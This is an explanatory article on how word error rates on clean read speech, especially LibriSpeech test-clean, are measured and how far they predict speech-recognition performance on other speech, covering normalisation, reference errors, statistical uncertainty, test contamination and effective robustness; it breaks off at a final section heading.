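# Clean-speech error rates as evidence of robustness in speech recognition

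## What a clean-speech error rate measures

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text for voice assistants, dictation programs, in-car controls and transcription services. Researchers and developers usually compare ASR systems by word error rate (WER), roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. They usually measure it on clean speech, meaning clear recordings with little noise, most often of someone reading aloud close to a microphone. On the best-known test of this kind, the leading systems of 2026 get about one word in a hundred wrong. People often treat such a figure as evidence that a system is reliable in general. The strength of that evidence depends on the WER formula and on whose speech the test includes.

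Most modern systems consist of a single neural network that learns from recordings paired with text. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, contrast this with the older practice of training an acoustic model, a pronunciation dictionary and a language model separately and then joining them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe the steps for Whisper, a family of models from the company OpenAI. The software cuts the audio into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window has in each of 80 frequency bands. One part of the network, the encoder, turns this sequence into a more abstract one. Another part, the decoder, then produces the text piece by piece, and each piece depends both on the audio and on the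 text so far. (So the decoder is partly a model of plausible English. That helps with a mumbled word, and it can also produce words that nobody said.)

### Counting the errors

To score a system, an evaluator needs a reference transcript, a human-made text against which to compare the output. The output can go wrong by substituting one word for another, by deleting a word or by inserting one. If S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference, then

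$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

This is the standard definition, and *Learning from Distribution* (2026), a paper on speech language models, gives it in the same form.

The counting takes some work, because the two texts need not have the same length. Suppose a system misses the first word of a ten-word sentence and gets the other nine right. A comparison position by position would mark nearly every word as wrong. Scoring programs therefore look for the alignment of the two word sequences that needs the fewest corrections, and that smallest number of corrections is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), computed over words instead of letters. Write $d(i,j)$ for the edit distance between the first *i* words of the reference and the first *j* words of the output. Then $d(i,0)=i$, since every word is missing, and $d(0,j)=j$, since every word is extra. For everything else,

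$$d(i,j) = \min\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c \,\}$$

where *c* is 0 if the *i*-th reference word and the *j*-th output word are the same, and 1 if they differ. The options inside the braces are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution, in that order. The program fills in a grid of these values, and the last cell holds S + D + I.

Take the reference "turn off the kitchen light now" and the output "turn on the kitchen lights":

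| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | turn | off | the | kitchen | light | now |
| Output | turn | on | the | kitchen | lights | – |
| Error | | substitution | | | substitution | deletion |

That makes two substitutions and one deletion in six words, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. (Deleting "light" and putting "lights" in place of "now" would cost the same. The total has one value, but the choice of which words to blame is sometimes arbitrary.)

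To score a whole test set, evaluators normally divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, so a long recording counts for more than a short one. Before counting errors, they usually apply text normalisation rules, which remove differences in spelling, case and format.

WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. If a speaker says only "stop" and the system outputs "stop the music please", the three insertions against one reference word give a WER of 300%. Clear read speech rarely causes so many insertions. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant, reports a WER of 5.70% on clean speech, of which insertions account for less than 0.2 percentage points.

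### LibriSpeech, and what "clean" means in it

The clean recordings in most of these comparisons come from LibriSpeech, a corpus of about 1,000 hours of English speech. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues built it from audiobooks that volunteers had recorded for the LibriVox project and took the reference transcripts from the books' text (*Librispeech*, 2015). The corpus has two standard test sets, test-clean and test-other.

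The names "clean" and "other" reflect how accurately a recogniser transcribed each speaker, not a measurement of background noise. Panayotov and colleagues trained the recogniser on speech from the Wall Street Journal corpus (people reading news articles aloud), ran it over the audiobooks with the help of a simple language model of each book, and ranked the speakers by WER. They then split the ranking roughly in the middle, putting speakers with lower error rates in the "clean" pool and the rest in the "other" pool. They wanted the "clean" pool to have better recordings, on average, and accents closer to US English.

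Test-clean contains about eight minutes of speech from each of 20 men and 20 women drawn at random from the clean pool, about 5 hours and 20 minutes in all. Test-other was meant to be harder, so its speakers came from the third quartile of a ranking by difficulty, which left out the hardest quarter.

The speakers in test-clean were drawn from those whose speech an earlier recogniser had transcribed comparatively well. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark with an easier and a harder part, but a strange basis for judging whether speech recognition works for people in general, and *Librispeech* does not recommend using it that way.

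Test-clean became the standard for mostly practical reasons. The official download page, OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, offers the data under a free licence, already divided into training, development and test portions that share no speakers. Panayotov and colleagues also released language models and scripts for building a complete system. Their acoustic models trained on LibriSpeech made fewer errors on the Wall Street Journal test sets than models trained on the Wall Street Journal recordings, which gave other groups another reason to use the corpus. Once many groups had trained on the same hours and reported results on the same 2,620 clips, a new system had to be tested on those clips to be compared with earlier ones. Radford and colleagues say they chose LibriSpeech as a reference dataset for this reason, citing its central role in research and the many released models trained on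 it.

Researchers know that the test is easy. *Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025), a study of how to shrink one of the Whisper models, calls test-clean an easy evaluation task but still reports results on it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of more than 60 systems, keeps both LibriSpeech sets but averages them with six other English sets, which include meetings, earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament.

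### From 5.3% to about 1%

*Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on a recogniser from the Chinese technology company Baidu, reported a WER of 5.33% on test-clean in the year LibriSpeech appeared. Baidu's previous system had scored 7.89%, and paid human transcribers scored 5.83%. The paper concluded that there was "little room for a generic speech system to further improve" on clean read speech unless it was adapted to the particular kind of recording.

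By 2021 the best published score was 1.4%, according to Radford and colleagues, who quote the Baidu prediction and call the improvement "massive and unanticipated". The prediction was wrong even for systems that hadn't been adapted to LibriSpeech. The record-setting systems had trained on LibriSpeech's own training portion, which is a sort of adaptation, but Whisper's developers used none of that data, and their Large V2 model still reached 2.7%, about half the Baidu figure.

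The best scores are now around 1.2%. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.23% and 1.19% for two successive generations of a dedicated recogniser. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports 1.18%, using the scoring code of the Open ASR Leaderboard. *FireRedAudio* (2026) claims the lowest test-clean error in its own comparison, which includes a rival at 1.22%. Developers produced all of these figures for their own systems, and each team chose which rivals to include. "About 1.2%" is therefore a safer description of the state of the art than any one record. The order among the leaders also means little, because every score quoted here is within a tenth of a point of the others, and the Greek-English paper treats differences of less than roughly one percentage point as noise.

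Error rates on test-other have also fallen greatly over eleven years, but their ratio to those on test-clean has changed little. The Baidu system made 2.5 times as many errors on test-other as on test-clean (13.25% against 5.33%). The ratio was 1.9 for Whisper Large V2 (5.2% against 2.7%) and is 2.3 for the Greek-English recogniser (2.68% against 1.18%). Both test sets are English audiobooks from the same project, and they differ mainly in who is reading and how well they recorded it.

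### What the human-parity claim compared

The claim that speech recognition reached human level on clean speech in 2015 comes from the comparison of 5.33% with 5.83%. The humans were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Two workers transcribed each clip, which typically lasted about five seconds. They could replay it as often as they liked, and spent an average of about 27 seconds on each transcription. The researchers then kept whichever of the two transcripts had fewer errors. This favours the humans a little, because picking the better transcript requires the reference.

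*Deep Speech 2* contains the same comparison for other kinds of speech, and these results travelled less widely:

| Test recordings | System, WER % | Paid workers, WER % |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal articles, 1992 set | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Wall Street Journal articles, 1993 set | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
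| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| European accents, English not the first language | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Sentences read without background noise | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| The same sentences read in buses, cafés and streets | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The system made fewer errors than the humans on read speech that was clean in the ordinary sense, and more on everything else, though the gap was narrow on test-other and on Indian accents. The last two rows best isolate the effect of noise because they use the same sentences. Without noise, the system and the humans have about the same error rate. In real noise, the human error rate rises by about 8 points and the system's by about 18. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the row without noise alone.

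"Human level" is also less definite than it sounds. The Baidu researchers ran two small tests of the same system in Mandarin. On 250 utterances, a single transcriber had an error rate of 9.7%, against 5.7% for the system. On 100 utterances that five people labelled together, the people had an error rate of 4.0%, against 3.7% for the system. Most of the system's apparent lead disappears in the second test, where the main difference is that five people worked on the transcript instead of one.

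Radford and colleagues later compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings. They bought transcripts from five services, one of which gave its transcribers computer assistance. The assisted service had the lowest overall WER, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's, and the unassisted services also had lower WERs than Whisper, by a fraction of a point. This is better evidence of near-human performance than the 2015 result because the material is varied and the transcribers are professionals, though there are only 25 recordings. Radford and colleagues warn against treating human and machine scores on one test as measures of the same ability, because the machine, unlike the humans, has often trained on recordings like those in the test.

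### Four claims that borrow the same number

When someone cites a low clean-speech WER as evidence of quality, the conclusion might be any of the following:

1. The system transcribes speech similar to the test recordings well.
2. The system will do well on other speech.
3. The system serves all speakers.
4. The system resists manipulation.

People easily confuse these four, partly because words like "accurate" and "robust" cover all of them. A system can satisfy one and fail the next, so each needs its own kind of evidence.

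A test-clean error rate is direct evidence of performance on similar speech, meaning English prose read aloud by volunteers from the easier half of a ranking. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that standard evaluations generally measure performance on data like the training data, because developers almost always draw the test data at random from the same collection. He also argues that the celebrated successes of AI, including speech recognition, fail orders of magnitude more often than safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment allow in critical systems, even on the kind of data their designers had in mind. One wrong word in a hundred is excellent for a podcast transcript, but whether it is acceptable in a system that acts on spoken commands depends on the commands.

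Evidence about other speech has to come from other recordings, and even similar recordings can give very different results. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) tested two compact models on LibriSpeech and on two more public collections, FLEURS and Common Voice, which also consist of people reading prepared sentences. Both models made three to five times as many errors on FLEURS and Common Voice as on LibriSpeech. The Greek-English recogniser with 1.18% on test-clean has a WER of 8.50% on AMI, a set of recorded meetings, under the same scoring code. A buyer who planned to transcribe meetings and had seen only the 1.18% would have underestimated the error rate by a factor of about seven.

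A claim about all speakers needs a separate error rate for each group of speakers, because an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a system has a WER of 1% for 36 speakers and 10% for four others, and each speaker contributes the same number of words, the overall WER is only 1.9%. Panayotov and colleagues balanced men and women in test-clean, but the ranking by WER had already moved many of the people for whom a system might work badly into the other pool.

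Resistance to manipulation differs from the other kinds of robustness because a better sample of recordings isn't enough to measure it. People who read novels for LibriVox aren't trying to make software fail, but an attacker can try thousands of small changes to a recording and keep the one that works. An average error rate over ordinary clips doesn't limit how bad the worst case can be or how small a change can cause it. Evidence of resistance has to come from serious attempts to break the system, with stated limits on what the attackers knew and how much of the audio they could alter.

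### Signal-to-noise ratio

Experiments on noise and experiments on manipulation both add something to a recording of speech, and their results mean little without a statement of how much. The usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB). If *x* is the speech and *δ* (delta) is what the experimenter or attacker adds to it,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

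A digital recording is a long list of numbers, the samples, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of their squares. For two signals of the same length, the ratio therefore compares their typical amplitudes. A higher SNR means that the addition is weaker relative to the speech:

| SNR | Amplitude, speech to addition | Power, speech to addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
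| 5 dB | about 1.8 to 1 | about 3.2 to 1 |
| 10 dB | about 3.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 dB | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 40 dB | 100 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so some papers write the same quantity as ten times the logarithm of the power ratio. Each increase of 20 dB divides the amplitude of the added signal by ten. Radford and colleagues tested recognisers from 40 dB, which they call low noise, down to below 10 dB, and *REMORA* used 10 dB and 5 dB. Radford and colleagues set the noise level for each clip from that clip's power, so a quiet reader gets quieter noise than a loud one at the same nominal SNR.

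For a given recording, SNR depends only on the total energy of the added sound, so very different sounds can have the same SNR. A steady hiss through a ten-second recording has the same SNR as a bang that lasts a tenth of a second at ten times the amplitude. The hiss may blur every word a little, while the bang may wipe out one word and leave the rest intact. A random hiss can also have the same SNR as a waveform that an attacker has computed, sample by sample, to change the transcript.

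## What the score leaves out even on clean speech

Two laboratories can run the same system on the same clean recordings and publish different WERs. The figure depends on how the scoring program treats spelling, on mistakes in the reference transcripts, on which 40 speakers are in the test set, and on whether the training data included test material. Even without these problems, WER would still give every wrong word the same weight.

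### Spelling, fillers and numbers

Suppose the reference is "turn off the light" and a system outputs "Turn off the light." with a capital and a full stop. A program that compares the words literally finds two errors in four words and reports a WER of 50% for a perfect transcription. Text normalisation, applied to both texts, is there to prevent this. The rules that Radford and colleagues released with Whisper expand contractions, convert British spellings to American ones, rewrite spoken numbers as digits, and delete fillers such as "um", along with any text in brackets. Some invented examples:

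| Reference | Output | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| you're late | you are late | 2 | 0 |
| ten thousand dollars | $10,000 | 3 | 0 |
| um I agree | I agree | 1 | 0 |
| the colour faded | the color faded | 1 | 0 |
| turn off the light | turn on the light | 1 | 1 |

These rules can matter more than the choice of system. Radford and colleagues found that normalisation cut WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the references, such as a space between a word and its contraction. If one paper normalises and another doesn't, a twofold difference between their figures may have nothing to do with how well the systems recognise speech.

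Someone has to choose the transcription rules, and often there is no right choice. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) ask whether a transcriber should write "wanna" or "want to", whether to include "uh", and how to spell the name of the musician deadmau5, which is pronounced "dead mouse". They say it depends on how the transcript will be used, since hesitations may help a dialogue system but are unwanted in an email.

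Radford and colleagues wrote their normalisation rules by looking through transcripts for places where the score penalised Whisper for something harmless. They warn that rules made this way may fit Whisper's style better than other systems'. They therefore rescored everything with a normaliser from FairSpeech, an unrelated project. On most datasets the two sets of rules helped Whisper and its rivals about equally. On three (the Wall Street Journal recordings and two collections of telephone calls), the Whisper rules lowered Whisper's own error rate noticeably more, because of how they handled contractions and sums of money, such as "sixty-eight million dollars" against "$68 million". It seems fair not to count such differences as errors. But nobody had gone through the rival systems' output in the same way, so harmless differences there may still count as errors.

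The Open ASR Leaderboard makes scores comparable by evaluating every system the same way. Srivastav and colleagues apply one pipeline, closely modelled on Whisper's, to the references and to every system's output, and they run each contributor's evaluation script themselves before listing a result. By March 2026 they had listed 86 systems. They rank systems by the unweighted average of their WERs on the separate datasets, so the 5.4 hours of test-clean count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. Because the pipeline is so close to Whisper's, a system whose transcripts follow Whisper's conventions may still have a small advantage.

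### A floor made of transcript errors

Reference transcripts contain mistakes too. If one reference word in 200 is wrong, a system that transcribes every spoken word correctly still gets a WER of about 0.5%. That would be a small part of an overall WER of 20%, but about two-fifths of a WER of 1.2%. LibriSpeech's references come from printed books, so if a volunteer misread a word and the mistake stayed in the corpus, a system is marked wrong for transcribing what the volunteer said and right for guessing the printed word.

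Switchboard, a much-used test set of telephone conversations, is a well-documented case of bad references. Faria, Janin and colleagues, in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), corrected its transcripts and departed from the official scoring method. Together these changes brought the best research system down to 2.3%, and some commercial systems below 5%. For the corrections they could consult four independent transcripts from human transcription services, and they kept the output of the recognisers out of it, which matters because otherwise the corrections might have favoured whichever system they had looked at. The vast majority of the changes turned out to have a dull cause. A script that came with the test set had introduced faults while converting the transcripts to another file format. (Since the 2.3% reflects both the corrections and the new scoring,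 it doesn't tell us how much of the old error rate came from bad references alone.)

Newer test sets also have errors in their reference transcripts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, checked the references of two public sets by hand, VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament) and Earnings22 (company earnings calls), and published corrected versions. It dropped a third set, meetings recorded with a distant microphone, because the transcripts had so many errors that fixing them would have required many judgement calls.

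Differences in transcription style and errors in the reference transcripts both make systems look worse than they are. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) scored systems against several transcripts of the same speech, written to opposing style rules. They concluded that published WERs probably greatly overstate the number of errors that affect the content. The researchers work for Rev, which sells transcription, but their conclusion fits the Switchboard case. The true rate of misrecognition on test-clean may therefore well be lower than 1.2%. The leading systems may now differ mainly in how they handle the benchmark's flawed or ambiguous words, which would make it less useful for comparing them.

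### How many errors separate 2.0% from 1.6%

The reference transcripts of test-clean contain about 52,600 words, or roughly 1,300 for each of its 40 speakers. A WER of 2.0% is therefore about 1,052 errors, and a WER of 1.6% is about 842. The difference is about 210 errors, or five per speaker.

Is that more than luck? The simplest calculation treats every word as an independent trial with error probability *p*, like the toss of a biased coin. (Insertions don't quite fit this picture, but at low error rates there are few of them.) The standard error of the measured rate over *N* words is then

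$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{52{,}600}} \approx 0.0006$$

or 0.06 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 1.88% to 2.12%, and 1.6% is far outside.

But words aren't independent trials. A speaker with an unusual voice or a poor microphone produces errors all through the recording, and another speaker produces almost none. The next thousand words from the same person say little about how the system would do with someone else. If the speakers' individual error rates have a standard deviation of *σ* (sigma), and there are *K* speakers who contribute equally, the standard error becomes roughly

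$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}}$$

Suppose *σ* is one percentage point, a reasonable guess for an average of 2%. With 40 speakers, the standard error is 0.17 points and the interval runs from about 1.67% to 2.33%, nearly three times as wide as before. The test is about as precise as one with 6,800 independent words. More recordings of the same 40 people would barely help, because the second term shrinks only when *K* grows.

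Two systems tested on the same speakers are easier to compare than these intervals suggest, because a difficult speaker tends to be difficult for both. If the differences between the two systems' error rates for each speaker have a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval around the overall gap is about ±2*s*/√40, or ±0.32*s*. A gap of 0.4 points is then distinguishable from zero as long as *s* is below about 1.25 points, which seems likely for two broadly similar systems. Two successive Qwen recognisers scored 1.23% and 1.19%, a gap of 21 errors in the whole test set. For that gap to be distinguishable from zero, *s* would have to be below 0.13 points. A single word is 0.08 points of one speaker's score, so the two systems' error counts would have to be within a word or two of each other for nearly every speaker.

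In practice an evaluator needn't guess *σ* or *s*. Resampling by speaker (a form of what statisticians call the bootstrap) estimates the uncertainty directly:

1. Draw 40 speakers at random from the 40 in the test set, putting each one back after the draw, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the clips of the speakers drawn, counting a speaker's clips twice if the speaker came up twice, and compute the WER of both systems on them.
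3. Record the difference, and repeat the whole procedure a thousand times or more.
4. Sort the recorded differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Drawing single clips instead of speakers would repeat most of the original mistake, because it treats two clips from one person as if they came from two people. Even drawing by speaker accounts only for the chance involved in picking these 40 people from the easier half of LibriSpeech's ranking, and can't account for kinds of speaker who could never have been picked. Aksënova and colleagues recommend checking that test sets are large enough for a change to be statistically significant, but said in 2021 that they knew of little such work in speech recognition.

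### Training on the test's own material

A developer can lower a system's error rate on test-clean without making it better at anything else. One legitimate way is to train it on LibriSpeech's own training portion, which is provided for that purpose. The system then adapts to volunteers' home microphones, the vocabulary of old books and the spelling conventions of the transcripts. All of this helps on test-clean, but some of it is useless for transcribing a meeting. Radford and colleagues cite an example from image recognition, in which further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, raised a model's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2% but didn't improve its average accuracy on seven other collections showing the same kinds of object.

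The other way is contamination, when the test data ends up in the training data, usually by accident. This has happened with the text of LibriSpeech. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train large language models (LLMs), for the 210 books behind LibriSpeech's development and test sets. They found the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 clips, about 62%. This matters because some newer recognisers, including 12 of the open-source systems that Srivastav and colleagues count, use an LLM as their decoder, and that LLM may already have been trained on the text of the test clips.

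To measure the leak's effect, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of LLMs from scratch. The only difference within each pair was that one model's training text included 82 books containing LibriSpeech test or development sentences that the Pile lacks. That model became measurably more likely to produce sentences from those books. Adding more ordinary text didn't dilute the effect, and including the books twice strengthened it. The effect was much smaller when the researchers instead used 82 books from LibriSpeech's training portion, so the main cause was memorization of particular sentences rather than general exposure to old books.

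They then connected the largest models to a speech encoder and measured WER. With the leak, WER on test-clean fell from 3.94% to 3.50% for sentences from the leaked books. But it also fell from 3.96% to 3.61% for the other sentences, where a leak shouldn't help, and it didn't improve at all on test-other. So the leak itself may have lowered WER by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is hard to tell from chance.

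This experiment leaked only text. A recogniser trained on the test recordings and their transcripts could presumably gain much more, and few people check for leaked audio. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) does not compare training audio with test audio, and notes that earlier contamination checks also mostly compared text. Radford and colleagues removed overlapping transcripts from Whisper's training data only for the test sets they considered at higher risk, and the one they name is a collection of TED talks. LibriVox recordings are free to download, so a developer who gathers speech from the web could pick up test-clean without noticing.

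### Private and newly recorded tests

Srivastav and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the public test sets are free of contamination. The obvious remedy is to test on recordings that no developer has. In May 2026 the leaderboard added about 30 hours of unpublished English speech from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. Some of it is read aloud and some is conversational, and the speakers have American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, says in its announcement, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), that the new recordings are meant to guard against "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on a benchmark without any real improvement. Users can see averages for read and conversational speech and for American and other accents, but not scores for individual sets, so that developers can't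 tune a model to one of them.

Private data has a weakness too. A speech researcher commenting on the announcement pointed out that both companies also sell training data to the makers of ASR systems. Hugging Face has asked them not to sell the test recordings, but concedes that a customer with similar recordings could have an advantage. This is partly why the private sets don't count towards the default ranking. Readers can switch them on to see how the order changes.

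Artificial Analysis gave half the weight in its index to its own private set of 469 recordings of the kind of speech that voice assistants receive, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. In its June 2026 comparison of live transcription systems, one from ElevenLabs led on the private set (2.8%), one from AssemblyAI on VoxPopuli (2.0%) and one from Cartesia on Earnings22 (5.3%). Some developers might have tuned their systems to the public sets, but it is equally possible that different systems are good at different kinds of speech, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

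The largest of the new tests has the same problem. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 690 hours of speech from YouTube, preferring recent videos where possible to reduce overlap with existing training data. One ElevenLabs system had WERs of 2.94% and 3.87% on two older sets of read Indonesian, and 22.91% on the new Indonesian recordings. The new recordings are also harder, because they are mostly spontaneous conversation while the older sets consist of prepared sentences, so the increase can't simply be attributed to contamination. Isolating contamination would require recording new volunteers reading newly written prose in the manner of LibriSpeech, and comparing the scores with those on test-clean.

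### Which words are wrong

If a speaker says "turn off the light" and a voice-controlled switch transcribes it as "turn on the light", the switch has made one error in four words, for a WER of 25%. Transcribing "light" as "lights" gives the same WER. The first error does the opposite of what the speaker wanted and the second does no harm, but WER doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

Aksënova and colleagues point out that for voicemail, a system with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong is worse than one with a WER of 3.5% that gets the numbers right. A buyer comparing only WER would choose the first system. An average can hide such a weakness because the words that matter are often a small share of the total.

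A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a paper on using recognisers to check synthetic speech, reports a test of three recognisers on human recordings of LibriSpeech sentences. One missed 1.5% of the common words and 32.9% of the very rare ones. The other two missed 31.8% and 30.3% of the very rare words. For 54% of the words the first recogniser missed, at least one of the others got the word right from the same audio, perhaps by guessing from context, so the recordings account for only some of the errors. Names, places and technical terms are often rare words, and a listener usually can't reconstruct them from the rest of the sentence.

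One alternative is to compare meanings. A language model converts the reference and the output into two long lists of numbers, **u** and **v**, which it has learned to place close together for texts with similar meanings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the model treats the two texts as nearly equivalent. The measure therefore penalizes "lights" for "light" very little, without needing a special rule. It may also penalize "on" for "off" very little, because the two commands share a topic and all their other words, so a measure of this kind needs checking against human judgement. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) describes such a check on test-clean, with 1,000 comparisons in which annotators saw a reference and two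 different outputs and chose the better one. Even the conventional measures, WER and the character error rate (which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words), ranked the study's four systems differently on test-clean.

The other alternative is to measure task success, such as the share of spoken commands that the device carries out correctly, or the share of phone numbers with every digit right. This measure always counts "on" for "off" as a failure and ignores an error in "lights" that doesn't change what the device does. Someone has to define the task and label the correct actions, and the result doesn't carry over to a different product.

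Researchers still use WER mainly because it avoids these complications. It needs only a transcript and a few lines of code, it doesn't depend on a second model that may be wrong or go out of date, and it lets researchers compare a new result with one from 2015. Radford and colleagues noted in 2022 that some measures closer to human judgement looked promising but that none was widely used. A developer who knows which words matter can keep WER for comparison and report a separate error rate for those words, which requires little more than a list of them.

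## How well a clean score predicts results on other speech

Systems that do well on test-clean also tend to do well on other speech, so the score is useful to someone with other recordings to transcribe. It separates poor systems from decent ones fairly reliably, but two decent systems with the same score can have error rates that differ by a factor of two or more on other recordings.

### Effective robustness

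Almost every recogniser makes more errors on unfamiliar speech than on test-clean. A distribution shift is a difference between the speech in a system's training or test data and the speech it processes in use. When WER rises after such a shift, the system may be handling the shift badly, or the new recordings may be harder for every system. Comparing the system with others helps to separate these explanations.

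Effective robustness is a way of making that comparison, which Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Radford and colleagues applied to speech. Take a group of ordinary systems, and write *x* for a system's WER on a reference dataset and *y* for its WER on some other dataset. In the simplest case, a straight line through the group gives the WER to expect on the second dataset from a system with a given score on the first:

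$$\hat{y}(x) = a + bx$$

The effective robustness of a new system is its distance below that line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \hat{y}(x) - y$$

A positive value means that the system makes fewer errors on the second dataset than its reference score would predict.

Figures from Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, are enough for an example. They tested many systems on test-clean and on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks. Six of the systems belong to two related families, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn first from audio without transcripts and then from LibriSpeech's transcribed training portion. A least-squares line through those six has *a* ≈ 9.0 and *b* ≈ 2.6. The last two rows are systems with other training data, which played no part in fitting the line:

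| System | Test-clean WER, % | TED talks WER, % | Expected from the line | Effective robustness, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 1.8 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 2.1 | 14.7 | 14.4 | −0.3 |
| HuBERT Large | 2.1 | 14.7 | 14.4 | −0.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, "robust" version | 2.6 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.0 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 0.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 3.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 | −0.3 |
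| Canary (from the chip company NVIDIA) | 1.7 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| Whisper Large V2 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 7.1 |

(These error rates are higher than others for the same systems, because Shah and colleagues removed only punctuation and capitals before scoring.)

Among the six LibriSpeech-trained systems, the error rate on test-clean predicts the error rate on TED talks very well. The line relating the two comes within half a point of every system, and each one-point reduction on test-clean goes with a reduction of about 2.6 points on TED talks. For Whisper, the same line is off by seven points. The relation therefore depends on how the systems were trained, and a buyer can't rely on it to compare systems with different training.

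Effective robustness is an odd target because a model can score higher on it by doing worse on clean speech. Whisper's effective robustness would have gone up if it had made more errors on test-clean and just as many on TED talks. That is a good reason to also report the plain average over many datasets, as Radford and colleagues do, calling it overall robustness.

### Two systems at 2.7%

In 2022 Radford and colleagues looked for the LibriSpeech-trained system closest to Whisper Large V2 on test-clean, and found a version of wav2vec 2.0 Large. Both had a WER of 2.7%. They then ran both on 13 other English test sets, using the same text normalisation throughout:

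| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 Large, WER % | Whisper Large V2, WER % |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading sentences | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Average of the 13 sets other than test-clean | 29.3 | 12.8 |

Whisper made fewer errors than the other system on all 13 test sets: 16% fewer on LibriSpeech test-other and at least 46% fewer on each of the rest. A developer who checked only the two LibriSpeech sets would have thought the systems nearly equal.

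The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), is an even clearer case. Its WER on test-clean was 6.7%, which would rank it far down the list, but on the other datasets it was roughly as good as the best LibriSpeech-trained system.

Whisper's 2.7% error rate on clean speech is a poor estimate of its error rate on other speech. Its average error rate on the other test sets is nearly five times as high, and its error rate on AMI meetings recorded with a distant microphone was 36.4%. A system with high effective robustness loses less accuracy on other speech than its rivals do, but the loss can still be large.

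Both systems are now old, but the gap between kinds of training remains. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) includes error rates for a LibriSpeech-trained wav2vec 2.0 system and for Canary. On company earnings calls, the rate was 11.1% for wav2vec 2.0 and 3.2% for Canary. The rates were 14.3% and 6.4% on European Parliament speeches, and 10.3% and 7.9% on TED talks. The accuracy lost by choosing the wrong system therefore depends heavily on what someone wants to transcribe.

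Researchers were complaining about this problem before Whisper was released. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial systems on real conversations and on a public benchmark, and found word error rates well above the best published results. Most of the researchers worked for Avaya, whose business involves such conversations, so they had reason to care about the difference.

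### Why the training data matters

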